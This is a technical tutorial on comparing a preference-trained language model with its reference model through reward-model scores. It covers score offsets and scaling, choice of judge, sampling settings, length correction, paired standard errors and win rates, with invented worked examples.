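# Using reward-model scores to compare a trained language model with its reference model

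## What is compared: the policy, the reference model and the judge's scores

Developers usually finish a large language model by training it on preferences. People or another model pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. A common way to check whether this helped is to sample answers from the model before and after this training, score them all with another trained model, and compare the average and spread of the two sets of scores.

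In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) plotted the reward-model scores of successive versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, from one trained only to imitate human-written answers to ones that had also gone through several rounds of preference training. The distribution shifted toward higher scores, which they attributed to the worst answers gradually disappearing. To choose among candidate models in each round, they first looked at how far the score had risen, because that was cheap and quick, and later checked the major versions with human raters.

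Suppose two models answer the same 500 prompts, eight times each, and one judge scores all 8,000 answers. The older model's scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, while the newer model's have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 2.4. The newer model scores higher on average, but its scores are also more spread out. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the scores measure and what causes the extra spread.

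### The two models and the judge

The newer model in this example, the one being tested, is called the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the tokens' probabilities. The policy therefore defines a probability distribution over answers *y* to a prompt *x*, written π(*y*|*x*).

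The *reference model*, π_ref, is the model from which the policy's training started. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline, in which supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with desirable answers produces this model. During preference training, developers keep a frozen copy of it to measure how far the policy has moved. Training pipelines have grown longer since 2023. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes pipelines with many rounds of training, some of which merge several specialist models into one at the end. The final model then has several earlier checkpoints, and its gain over the first is a different quantity from its gain over the most recent, so a comparison has to name the checkpoint it uses.

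A *learned judge* is any trained model that evaluates answers. One common kind is the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers typically build one by adding a small linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score. The other common kind is a language model with written instructions for judging. It reads a prompt and two answers and returns a verdict for one of them or a tie.

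Whether a judge was used to train the policy matters as much as what kind of judge it is. The *training judge* is the one whose scores or verdicts the policy learned from, while a *held-out judge* took no part in training the policy. Touvron and colleagues used a second, more general reward model alongside their own to guard against scores drifting away from human preferences. A *gold evaluator* is whatever an experiment treats as correct, and it can itself be a reward model. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) uses a reward model fitted to human preferences as its gold evaluator and keeps it out of training.

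Sampling many answers to one prompt from a policy and scoring each with a reward model gives a distribution of scores. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the policy as a generator of rewards in this sense, and points out that when the scoring is deterministic, all the randomness comes from the policy. Two policies with the same mean score can differ greatly in how often they produce a very high score. Estimating the distribution takes repeated draws. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses 64 answers per prompt from a supervised model to get the mean and standard deviation of its scores on each prompt. The *mean gain* is the policy's average score minus the reference model's, on the same prompts and with the same judge, and is 0.6 in the invented example.

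### What the training maximises

A higher score from the training judge should surprise nobody, since the training aims at it. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

where *r* is the reward model's score. The first term is the expected score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the coefficient β sets its strength. Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty made training more stable and reduced the cases where answers scored well with the reward model and badly with people.

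*KL divergence*, the quantity inside the penalty, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each with probability 0.5, and the policy gives A with probability 0.75. The divergence is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13 nats. It would be zero if the two models assigned the same probabilities. The order of the models matters because the average is taken over the policy's answers; swapping the models in this example gives about 0.14 nats.

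Now let the reward model score A at 1.1 and B at 0, and set β to 1.

| Probability of A | Expected score | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (reference model) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Always answering A earns the highest score and the lowest value of the objective. The row in the middle is in fact the best possible policy here. Lambert derives the general solution, which reweights the reference model's answers by their scores:

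$$\pi_\star(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

*Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities on each prompt sum to one. Since exp(1.1) is about 3, A becomes three times as likely as B. If β were 0.1, the same scores would make B about one answer in 60,000. Touvron and colleagues used 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, but a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

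*Best-of-n* raises scores without training by drawing n answers from a model and keeping the one the judge scores highest. In the example with n = 2, both of the reference model's draws are B with probability 0.25. Otherwise A is kept, so best-of-2 returns A with probability 0.75, which happens to match the trained policy's distribution. When Touvron and colleagues plotted the best and median scores among up to 100 answers per prompt, the best score rose with the number of draws while the median did not change.

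### Why a raw score means nothing alone

Most reward models learn from pairs, and the formula that turns pairs into scores is older than language models. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Ford, in 1957, with establishing when the comparisons pin down its parameters. In its present use it gives the probability that answer A beats answer B on prompt *x* as the logistic function σ of their score difference:

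$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers train the reward model so that the formula gives high probability to the answers people chose. The loss on each pair is −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

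Suppose someone adds a constant *c*(*x*) to every score on prompt *x*, with a different constant for each prompt if they like. Then

$$[r(x,A)+c(x)]-[r(x,B)+c(x)]=r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

and the constant drops out. Every predicted preference stays the same, and so does the training loss. If a reward model scores two answers to a factual question at 4 and 3, and two poems written for another prompt at −2 and −3, it predicts a 73% preference in both cases. A second reward model that scored the poems at 40 and 39 would fit the same data equally well. Nothing in the pairs says that the factual answer at 4 is better than the poem at −2.

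Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model, and its reward formula contains this offset. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward implicit in such a policy as β log(π/π_ref) + β log *Z*(*x*). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. In practice people leave it out, so the resulting scores omit a constant that differs from prompt to prompt.

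Adding an offset *c*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the mean gain. It raises the policy's average and the reference model's average on prompt *x* by the same amount, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The offsets may not cancel if the two models answer different prompts, or the same prompts in different proportions.

The offset appears to matter in practice. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and had them all score the same answers on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning prompts, the variance across the ten models averaged 4.71 for the better answer's score but only 0.09 for the difference between the better and worse answers' scores. On ordinary chat prompts, the two figures were 4.22 and 2.37. If the models had erred independently on the two answers, we would expect the variance of the difference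 to be about twice that of a single score. Even the chat result therefore suggests that a good part of the disagreement is offset, and on reasoning prompts nearly all of it is.

Touvron and colleagues, however, asked three annotators to rate answers on a seven-point scale and found their reward models' scores well calibrated against the ratings, despite the pairwise training. The pairwise loss leaves the offset for each prompt free, but a network that scores every prompt with the same weights may still learn roughly comparable offsets. This would need to be checked for each new judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) accordingly recommends a separate calibration step before anyone uses such scores as probabilities, for instance to decide whether an answer is safe enough to release.

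Even on the same prompt, a score difference depends on the judge's scale. Doubling all scores changes the predicted preferences (a 73% preference becomes 88%), while adding a constant to them does not, so gains from two judges need a common scale before they can be compared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the Bradley-Terry model's weaknesses that it does not allow ties, that it assumes people's preferences are never circular, and that it reduces every quality of an answer to a single scale. Because of that single scale, a policy that has become safer and less helpful can have a mean gain of zero.

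### Two questions and five sources of variance

People use the two histograms partly to decide whether the policy is better than the reference model. The mean gain in score is evidence that it is, to the extent that the judge is right. The usual reason to doubt this evidence is overoptimisation, in which the training judge's score keeps rising while quality, as measured by a gold evaluator, falls.

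The other question is whether the policy is *dependably* better. For a user, this might mean that few individual answers are worse than the reference model's would have been. Banerjee and colleagues instead define the risk of a policy update as the probability that the resulting policy fails to improve on the reference model under the true reward, given that the reward model is noisy. A policy could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

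Spread in the scores bears on both, but "the variance" can refer to any of five things:

- *Within-prompt variance*: one model's different answers to the same prompt get different scores.
- *Between-prompt variance*: a model's average score changes from prompt to prompt, in part because the judge's offset does.
- *Run-to-run variance*: policies trained separately with the same recipe end up with different average scores.
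- *Judge disagreement*: different judges give different scores to one answer.
- *Repeat-scoring noise*: one judge gives the same answer a different score the second time.

The standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.4 in the invented example come from one trained policy, one reference model and one judge that scored each answer once. They combine variance within prompts, variance between prompts and any variation in the judge's scores for the same answer. They do not include variance between training runs or disagreement between judges, even if more answers are drawn. Measuring those requires more training runs and more judges.

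## Preparing a fair comparison: judge, samples and score scale

### Training judge or held-out judge

The training judge needs the fewest extra resources because it is already running, and it can show whether the optimisation worked. If the policy's average score under this judge is no higher than the reference model's, something probably went wrong in training. Perhaps the learning rate was too low, or β was so large that the policy hardly changed. In that case, there is little reason to use a judge that needs more resources.

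Because of overoptimisation, a higher score from the training judge doesn't establish that the answers are better. A claim about quality needs a held-out judge and preferably some human raters.

Meta's work on Llama 2 in 2023 is an early example of using all of these. In each of five rounds, the team scored the candidates with their latest reward models. A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they kept collecting new comparisons from the newest policy. They also checked the results with a more general reward model trained on open-source preference data, and saw no divergence. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because their own reward models were also trained partly on open-source preference data, and judges that share data may share mistakes.

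The Llama 2 paper compared its models with ChatGPT. Its own reward models scored Llama 2 ahead on both helpfulness and safety from the third version onward. Because these judges might be biased toward Llama 2, the paper repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, randomly swapping the order of the two answers. The lead shrank, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters also compared the models' helpfulness on about 4,000 other prompts. They preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, which gives a win rate of about 52% if a tie counts as half a win. The prompts differed, so I would not read much into the exact gap between 60% and 52%. These results also measure a lead over a competitor, and a gain over the reference model might have shrunk by more or less.

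Two judges can even rank the same policies in opposite orders. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several methods and scored the results with ArmoRM, a public reward model that had also supplied the training signal. On one dataset, a method called SimPO reached an average score of 0.1539, while their own method, QRPO, reached 0.1504. They also ran AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. There SimPO's win rate was 39.2% and QRPO's was 65.6%. (Much of this reversal probably comes from the length of the answers, which I return to below.)

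SimPO, like DPO, doesn't call a reward model during training, but ArmoRM had ranked the pairs of answers that SimPO learned from, so ArmoRM was its training judge too. To confirm that a judge is held out, one therefore has to check both what labelled the preference data and what ran during training.

It makes sense to score the same answers with both kinds of judge. Once the answers exist, a second set of scores is usually easy to add.

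### Drawing the answers

*Prompts.* The comparison should use prompts that were used neither to train the policy nor to choose it. The policy may have learned good answers to the specific prompts it trained on. Touvron and colleagues sensibly used held-out prompts to decide when to stop training, but prompts used this way are no longer suitable for the final comparison. Matrenok and colleagues split each test set into two halves, one for choosing settings and the other for the reported numbers. For each method, model and dataset, they chose from 54 combinations of settings. If all 54 were equally good and each average score had an independent random error, the highest-scoring one would score about 2.3 standard errors above its true average. A fresh set of prompts would remove that advantage.

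Both models also need to answer the same prompts in the same proportions. Suppose a judge gives a model's factual answers an average of 4 and its poems an average of −2. The model's mean score is 1.0 if half the prompts are factual and 1.6 if 60% are. Changing the mix of prompts, without any training, therefore raises the mean by 0.6, as much as the mean gain in the invented example.

*Answers per prompt.* It takes at least two answers per prompt to separate within-prompt variance from between-prompt variance, and more answers give a better estimate. For roughly bell-shaped scores, the standard deviation estimated from eight answers to one prompt is typically off by about 27%, and from 64 answers by about 9%. Averaging over hundreds of prompts makes these errors much less important, but they still matter for any method that divides by each prompt's own standard deviation.

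More answers per prompt usually means fewer prompts, though. Take a model whose scores have a total variance of 4, half of it within prompts and half between them, and a budget of 4,000 answers:

- 500 prompts with eight answers each give its mean a standard error of √((2 + 2/8)/500), or about 0.067.
- 4,000 prompts with one answer each give √(4/4000), or about 0.032.

An evaluator who only wants the average should therefore use more prompts rather than more answers per prompt. Interpreting the variance requires several answers per prompt, so the evaluator has to either accept a noisier average or generate more answers in total.

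*Temperature* controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 1, each token is drawn from the model's probabilities. At temperature T, the model first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one, so a lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. Developers often combine this with *top-p* sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p.

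In the earlier prompt, answers A and B scored 1.1 and 0. If each answer is a single token and the model gives A with probability 0.75, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raises the odds of A from 3 to 3^(1/0.6), or about 6.2, and its probability to 0.86. The mean score rises from 0.83 to 0.95, and the variance falls from 0.23 to 0.14. If the model had given A with probability 0.25, the lower temperature would have reduced the mean from 0.28 to 0.15. Near temperature 0, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so the within-prompt variance nearly disappears.

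Temperatures are easy to mix by accident. Matrenok and colleagues sampled the reference answers for training at temperature 1, to match the reference model's distribution. For evaluation they used each model's recommended settings, a temperature of 0.6 or 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but comparing the stored reference answers from training with the policy answers from evaluation would measure the effect of temperature as well as that of training.

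The same temperature may also suit the two models differently. When Touvron and colleagues drew between 10 and 100 answers and kept the best, they found that preference training had changed the best temperature, which was between 1.2 and 1.3 for the trained model. I think running each model at its own best setting shows which product is better as shipped, while isolating the effect of training requires matching settings. Temperature 1 is the natural choice for claims about the two models' distributions, because the KL formula uses their unmodified probabilities. The deployment temperature is better for claims about what users will see. Both are worth running if the budget allows.

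Preference training often makes answers longer, so a length limit that hardly affects the reference model may cut off many of the policy's answers. Suppose the limit cuts off 5% of the policy's answers, regardless of their quality, and each loses 4 points. The mean score falls by 0.2, and a variance of 4 rises to 4.76. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that training had made the policy less dependable.

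The judge may have its own length limit. ArmoRM, as Matrenok and colleagues used it, read at most 2,048 tokens, so they removed examples in which the prompt and answer together were longer than that, which made up less than 1% of the chat data. New answers may still be too long even when the existing ones fit, so it is worth reporting how often each model's answers hit either limit.

Evaluators do not need to sample the reference model again for every new policy. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) compute their estimates from a fixed set of reference answers, which they reuse across training runs. Evaluations can also reuse one set, as long as the prompts, sampling settings and judge stay the same. But every comparison then shares the same sampling error. If the set's average score happens to be 0.05 too low, every policy's measured gain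 will be 0.05 too high.

### Centring and scaling the scores

A mean gain of 0.6 would be very large on ArmoRM's scale. On one dataset, SimPO training raised the model's score from 0.1293 to 0.1539, a gain of about 0.025. The same training raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.8% to 39.2%.

Lambert and colleagues recorded the scores that many public reward models gave on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The judges' scores differed in size and distribution. Few judges had bell-shaped distributions, fewer had distributions centred on 0, and none had both. These differences affect any comparison of means and variances across judges, but not RewardBench's accuracy figures, which only measure how often the better answer gets the higher score.

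Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed comparable scores in order to study how a training judge and a gold evaluator come apart. They shifted each judge's scores so that the model they started from had a mean of 0, and they scaled the gold evaluator's scores to a variance of 1. To adapt this recipe to an ordinary comparison, take the reference model's mean and standard deviation under a given judge, then apply them to both models:

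$$z(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)-\text{reference mean}}{\text{reference standard deviation}}$$

Subtracting a constant has no effect on the variance, because every score and the mean move together. Multiplying all scores by *c* multiplies every deviation from the mean by *c*, and the variance is the average squared deviation, so it grows by *c*². In the invented example:

| Scores | Reference mean | Policy mean | Reference variance | Policy variance |
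|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the judge gave them | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.00 | 5.76 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 10 | 16 | 400 | 576 |
| Centred and scaled | 0 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.44 |

In every row, the policy's variance is 1.44 times the reference model's, and the gain is 0.3 reference standard deviations. These are the more useful numbers to report. A rise in variance of 1.76 is almost uninformative on its own, because it would have been 176 if the judge's scores were ten times as wide.

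Both models' scores should be standardised with the same two constants. Standardising each model's scores by their own mean and standard deviation would give both sets a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the models' average scores could no longer be compared. This can happen unnoticed with scores taken from training logs. Touvron and colleagues, for instance, whitened their scores during training, which usually means shifting and scaling them to a standard mean and variance, for stability and to balance them against the KL penalty. A comparison should start from the raw scores.

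Gao and colleagues treated their training judges differently, rescaling each one's scores to fit the gold evaluator's preference probabilities on a separate set of pairs. They did this because the gold evaluator had labelled each training pair by marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, even when the two scores were nearly equal, so the labels carried no information about how close a pair was. After rescaling, a score difference of 1 should again mean roughly a 73% preference, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

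Fitting the scores to preference probabilities gives the better scale if the reader wants to know how often someone would prefer the policy's answer. Outside a synthetic experiment, estimating those probabilities requires several human votes on each pair of answers. Dividing the scores by the standard deviation of the reference model's scores needs no labels, but the result depends on how varied the prompts and the reference model's answers are.

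Centring and scaling also don't change the shape of the distribution, which matters if one judge reports raw scores and another uses the logistic function to convert them to numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy's two answers score −2 and 6, while the reference model's both score 1.5. The policy has the higher mean, 2.0 against 1.5. After the logistic function, the policy's scores are 0.12 and nearly 1.00, with a mean of 0.56, and the reference model's are both 0.82. The reference model now has the higher mean, although the order of the individual answers is the same. Converting each score to its quantile among the reference model's scores is one way to avoid this, because quantiles depend only on the order of the scores.

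### Correcting for length

Many judges give higher scores to longer answers, and preference training can teach a policy to exploit this. ArmoRM's developers had tried to remove the bias, but Matrenok and colleagues still observed it on answers unlike those used for that adjustment. They therefore reported a *length-controlled* score alongside the raw one, computed in three steps:

1. **Normalise.** For each prompt, sample answers from the reference model and find the mean and standard deviation of their scores and of their lengths. Then express each of the policy's answers in those units.
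2. **Regress.** Across all the policy's answers, fit a straight line that predicts normalised score from normalised length. Its slope, *k*, is the average rise in score for each extra standard deviation of length.
3. **Subtract.** Remove *k* times the normalised length from each normalised score, and convert the result back to the judge's original scale.

The steps combine into one formula, where μ_L and σ_L are the mean and standard deviation of the reference model's answer lengths on that prompt, and σ_r is the standard deviation of its scores:

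$$r_{\text{LC}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-k\,\frac{L(y)-\mu_L(x)}{\sigma_L(x)}\,\sigma_r(x)$$

Suppose the reference model's answers to a prompt average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and their scores average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 2.0. The policy writes a 300-token answer that scores 3.0. Its length is two standard deviations above the reference mean, so if *k* is 0.3, the correction is 0.3 × 2 × 2.0 = 1.2. The length-controlled score is therefore 1.8, which reduces the answer's lead over the reference average from 2.0 points to 0.8.

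Normalising by prompt is useful because some prompts call for longer answers. It fails when the reference model's answers to a prompt are all nearly the same length, since σ_L is then close to zero and a few extra tokens look like a huge deviation. Such prompts need a minimum σ_L or should be excluded from the regression.

The length correction can also raise a score. On the dataset where ArmoRM and AlpacaEval 2 disagreed, it raised QRPO's score from 0.1504 to 0.1556 and left SimPO's almost unchanged at 0.1535, putting QRPO slightly ahead. AlpacaEval 2's own length correction reduced QRPO's lead from 26 points to about 3 (49.8% against 47.0%). It seems that QRPO's answers were longer, and that ArmoRM scored longer answers lower in this case while the AlpacaEval judge scored them higher. After correcting for length, both judges scored the two methods similarly.

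The method's main weakness is that it removes any association between length and score, whatever the cause. If the policy's longer answers score well because they include a missing step in a proof or a necessary warning, the regression subtracts that real improvement just as it would subtract the effect of a judge that rewards padding. A length-controlled gain near zero is therefore compatible with a policy that has learned to give more complete answers.

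The length correction can also miss padding, because its slope is estimated from differences among the policy's own answers. If a policy made every answer exactly two standard deviations longer than the reference model's average, the normalised lengths would all be equal. There would be no slope to estimate, and anything the judge adds for length would stay in the gain. Real policies are less uniform, but the slope among their answers may still differ from the effect of the overall shift in length.

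The correction also reduces the variance of the policy's scores, although Matrenok and colleagues describe it as preserving the variance of the original rewards. Subtracting a fitted line removes a fraction of the variance equal to the square of the correlation between score and length, so a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of it. Anyone comparing variances should therefore use raw scores for both models or corrected scores for both.

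I would report the raw and length-controlled gains side by side. If they are similar, length probably isn't driving the result, unless the trained model pads its answers uniformly, which a comparison of average lengths would reveal. If they differ a lot, someone has to read a sample of the longer answers and decide whether the extra text is useful.

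## Comparing the two distributions: mean gain, win rate and tails

### Estimating the mean gain

Suppose both models have answered the same *n* prompts, *k* times each, and one judge has scored every answer. For each prompt, the evaluator averages the policy's scores, averages the reference model's scores and takes the difference. The estimated mean gain is the average of these differences over the prompts:

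$$d_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x_i,y_{ij})-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x_i,z_{ij}),\qquad \hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

Here the *y*'s are the policy's answers and the *z*'s are the reference model's. If every prompt has the same number of answers, subtracting the two overall means gives the same result. If some answers are missing, the overall means give more weight to prompts with more remaining answers, while averaging within each prompt first weights all prompts equally.

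The standard error should treat the prompt as the unit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, regards the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger population of questions. Two answers to one prompt are not independent draws from that population, because they share the prompt's difficulty and the judge's offset for it. The standard error therefore comes from the spread of the *n* differences:

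$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat g)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\hat g)^2}$$

Using answers as the unit can make a result look much more precise than it is. For the earlier model that answered 500 prompts eight times each, treating the 4,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.032 instead of 0.067.

A bootstrap should draw prompts at random with replacement, include every answer from both models to each drawn prompt, recompute the gain, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for comparing models that also resamples whole groups of answers. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful for tail measures that have no simple formula for the standard error.

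Prompts sometimes come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and then the group is the unit for calculating the standard error. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark built this way, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he accounted for the grouping.

### How much pairing helps

Suppose there are 400 prompts and the mean gain is 0.30. The per-prompt averages have a standard deviation of 2 under each model, and their correlation between the models is 0.9. The variance of the differences is

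$$2^2+2^2-2\times 0.9\times 2\times 2=0.8$$

so the standard error is √(0.8/400), or 0.045. An evaluator who ignored the pairing would leave out the last term on the left, which gives a variance of 8 and a standard error of 0.141.

| Analysis | Variance of difference | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 8.0 | 0.141 | 0.02 to 0.58 |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.100 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
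| Paired, correlation 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.21 to 0.39 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the unpaired analysis would need 4,000 prompts to match the paired one.

Pairing is especially useful with reward models. The reward model's offset for a prompt increases the spread of both models' averages but cancels in their difference. Benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong have no such offset, and the correlation between two models' scores tends to be lower. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models across many benchmarks. When each model answered each question once, the variance of the difference was usually about equal to the variance of one model's scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. A correlation of 0.9 is therefore optimistic for single right-or-wrong answers, but more plausible for reward-model scores averaged over several answers.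 Miller recommends reporting the correlation alongside the paired difference and its standard error. Readers who have only the two models' separate standard errors cannot calculate the paired interval.

The remaining variance arises because the true gain differs between prompts and because each average is computed from only a few sampled answers. If both models have a within-prompt variance of 2 in the example, sampling eight answers per prompt from each model contributes 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5 to the variance of 0.8. Sampling 32 answers instead reduces that contribution to 0.125 and narrows the interval to about 0.24 to 0.36.

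Wang found that answer sampling usually adds more to the standard error than question sampling once the comparison is paired. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from question sampling was about a sixth of that from answer sampling. A policy and its reference model are also closely related, so the same may hold for them. With a fixed budget, new prompts still help more than extra answers, but evaluators often run out of good prompts, and then extra answers can help a lot.

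Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise. In his true/false example, the model's probability of answering correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0 each answer becomes deterministic, and the variance between questions, which sampling more answers per question cannot reduce, rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

Comparing several policies requires a further correction. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to about 4%. On real data from six models, five of the 15 pairs differed at the 5% level, but only three still did after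 correction. A single policy tested against its reference model needs no correction, provided the evaluator chose that policy before seeing these results.

Even a correct interval leaves out variation between training runs and any errors the judge makes consistently.

### The calibrated reward and the win rate

A gain of 0.30 means little to a reader who does not know the judge's scale. One solution is to replace each score with its rank among the reference model's own answers to that prompt. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this the *calibrated reward*:

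$$C(x,y)=P_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,z)<r(x,y)\big]+\tfrac12\,P_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,z)=r(x,y)\big]$$

An answer with a calibrated reward of 0.9 scores higher than about 90% of what the reference model would have written.

The average calibrated reward of the policy's answers is the win rate. To see why, write the win rate on prompt *x* as an average over pairs, with one answer from each model:

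$$W(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\mathbf 1\{r(x,y)>r(x,z)\}+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1\{r(x,y)=r(x,z)\}\Big]$$

The symbol **1** equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. Hold the policy's answer *y* fixed. Averaging over *z* turns the first term into the probability that a reference answer scores lower, and the second into half the probability of a tie. Their sum is *C*(*x*, *y*), so

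$$W(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[C(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose the reference model's four answers to a prompt score 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0, and the policy's two answers score 1.0 and 1.5. The policy's 1.0 beats one reference answer and ties with two, so its calibrated reward is (1 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.5. The 1.5 beats three, so its calibrated reward is 0.75. The average is 0.625. Counting the eight pairs gives four wins, two ties and two losses, so the win rate is also 0.625 when ties count as half a win.

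The evaluator then averages the per-prompt win rates and computes the standard error from them, as with the mean gain. Eight answers from each model on 500 prompts produce 32,000 pairs, but these come from only 500 independent prompts.

Matrenok and colleagues define their quantile reward as the share of reference answers that score *less than or equal to* the given answer, so a tie counts as a full win. This makes no difference when scores almost never tie, but it inflates the win rate when ties are common. For example, if the judge gives whole-number grades and all the reference model's answers to a prompt get a 7, each answer has a quantile of 1 and the reference model's win rate against itself is 100%. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* keeps the same convention even when all the stored reference scores are equal, so an evaluator who borrows its calculation should change it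 to give ties half credit.

### What the win rate ignores

Any change to the judge's scores that preserves their order within each prompt leaves the win rate the same. Examples include doubling the scores, adding a different offset for each prompt and applying the logistic function. The earlier policy that scored −2 and 6 against the reference model's 1.5 had the higher mean before applying the logistic function but not after, while its win rate was 50% in both cases.

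Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give a more basic argument for the win rate. When people supply only comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering, so the average reward may not mean much.

A drawback of the win rate is that it counts a narrow win as much as a wide one. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) describes it as a natural choice for rewards learned purely from binary preferences, but inappropriate when the reward has an absolute scale. For example, if the score is the number of patients a triage system directs correctly, the size of each win matters.

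Mean gain and win rate always favor the same model when answers are scored only as right or wrong. The win rate is then ½ plus half the difference in success rates, so a policy that solves 70% of problems against the reference model's 60% has a win rate of 55%.

Reporting both the mean gain and the win rate is sensible when scores are graded. *InfAlign* (2024) plots expected raw reward as well as win rate, and its training method does better than the alternatives on both. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer science questions. GPT-4o graded the answers against a list of weighted criteria, and the average grade rose from 0.232 to 0.643. In a sample of 100 pairs, GPT-4o graded the trained model's answer higher in 80, while human raters preferred it in 72 and called 13 ties.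 Counting a tie as half a win gives a human win rate of 78.5%. The human result is more independent because GPT-4o had also labelled the data for the training judge. Both the mean and the win rate clearly show an improvement here.

### When the mean and the win rate disagree

Suppose the reference model always scores 0 on some prompt. The policy scores −0.1 with probability 0.8 and +2 with probability 0.2. Its mean gain is

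$$0.8\times(-0.1)+0.2\times 2=+0.32$$

but its win rate is only 20%. The policy is usually slightly worse and occasionally much better.

Which of these is right depends partly on what a difference of 0.1 means. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer an answer that scores 0.1 lower about 47.5% of the time, and one that scores 2 higher about 88% of the time. Averaging these predicted preferences gives 0.8 × 0.475 + 0.2 × 0.88, or about 56%. The 20% win rate instead treats every narrow loss as certain. If the judge's scores are calibrated to preference probabilities, the average predicted preference is a better estimate of how people would vote, but like the mean gain, it depends on the judge's scale.

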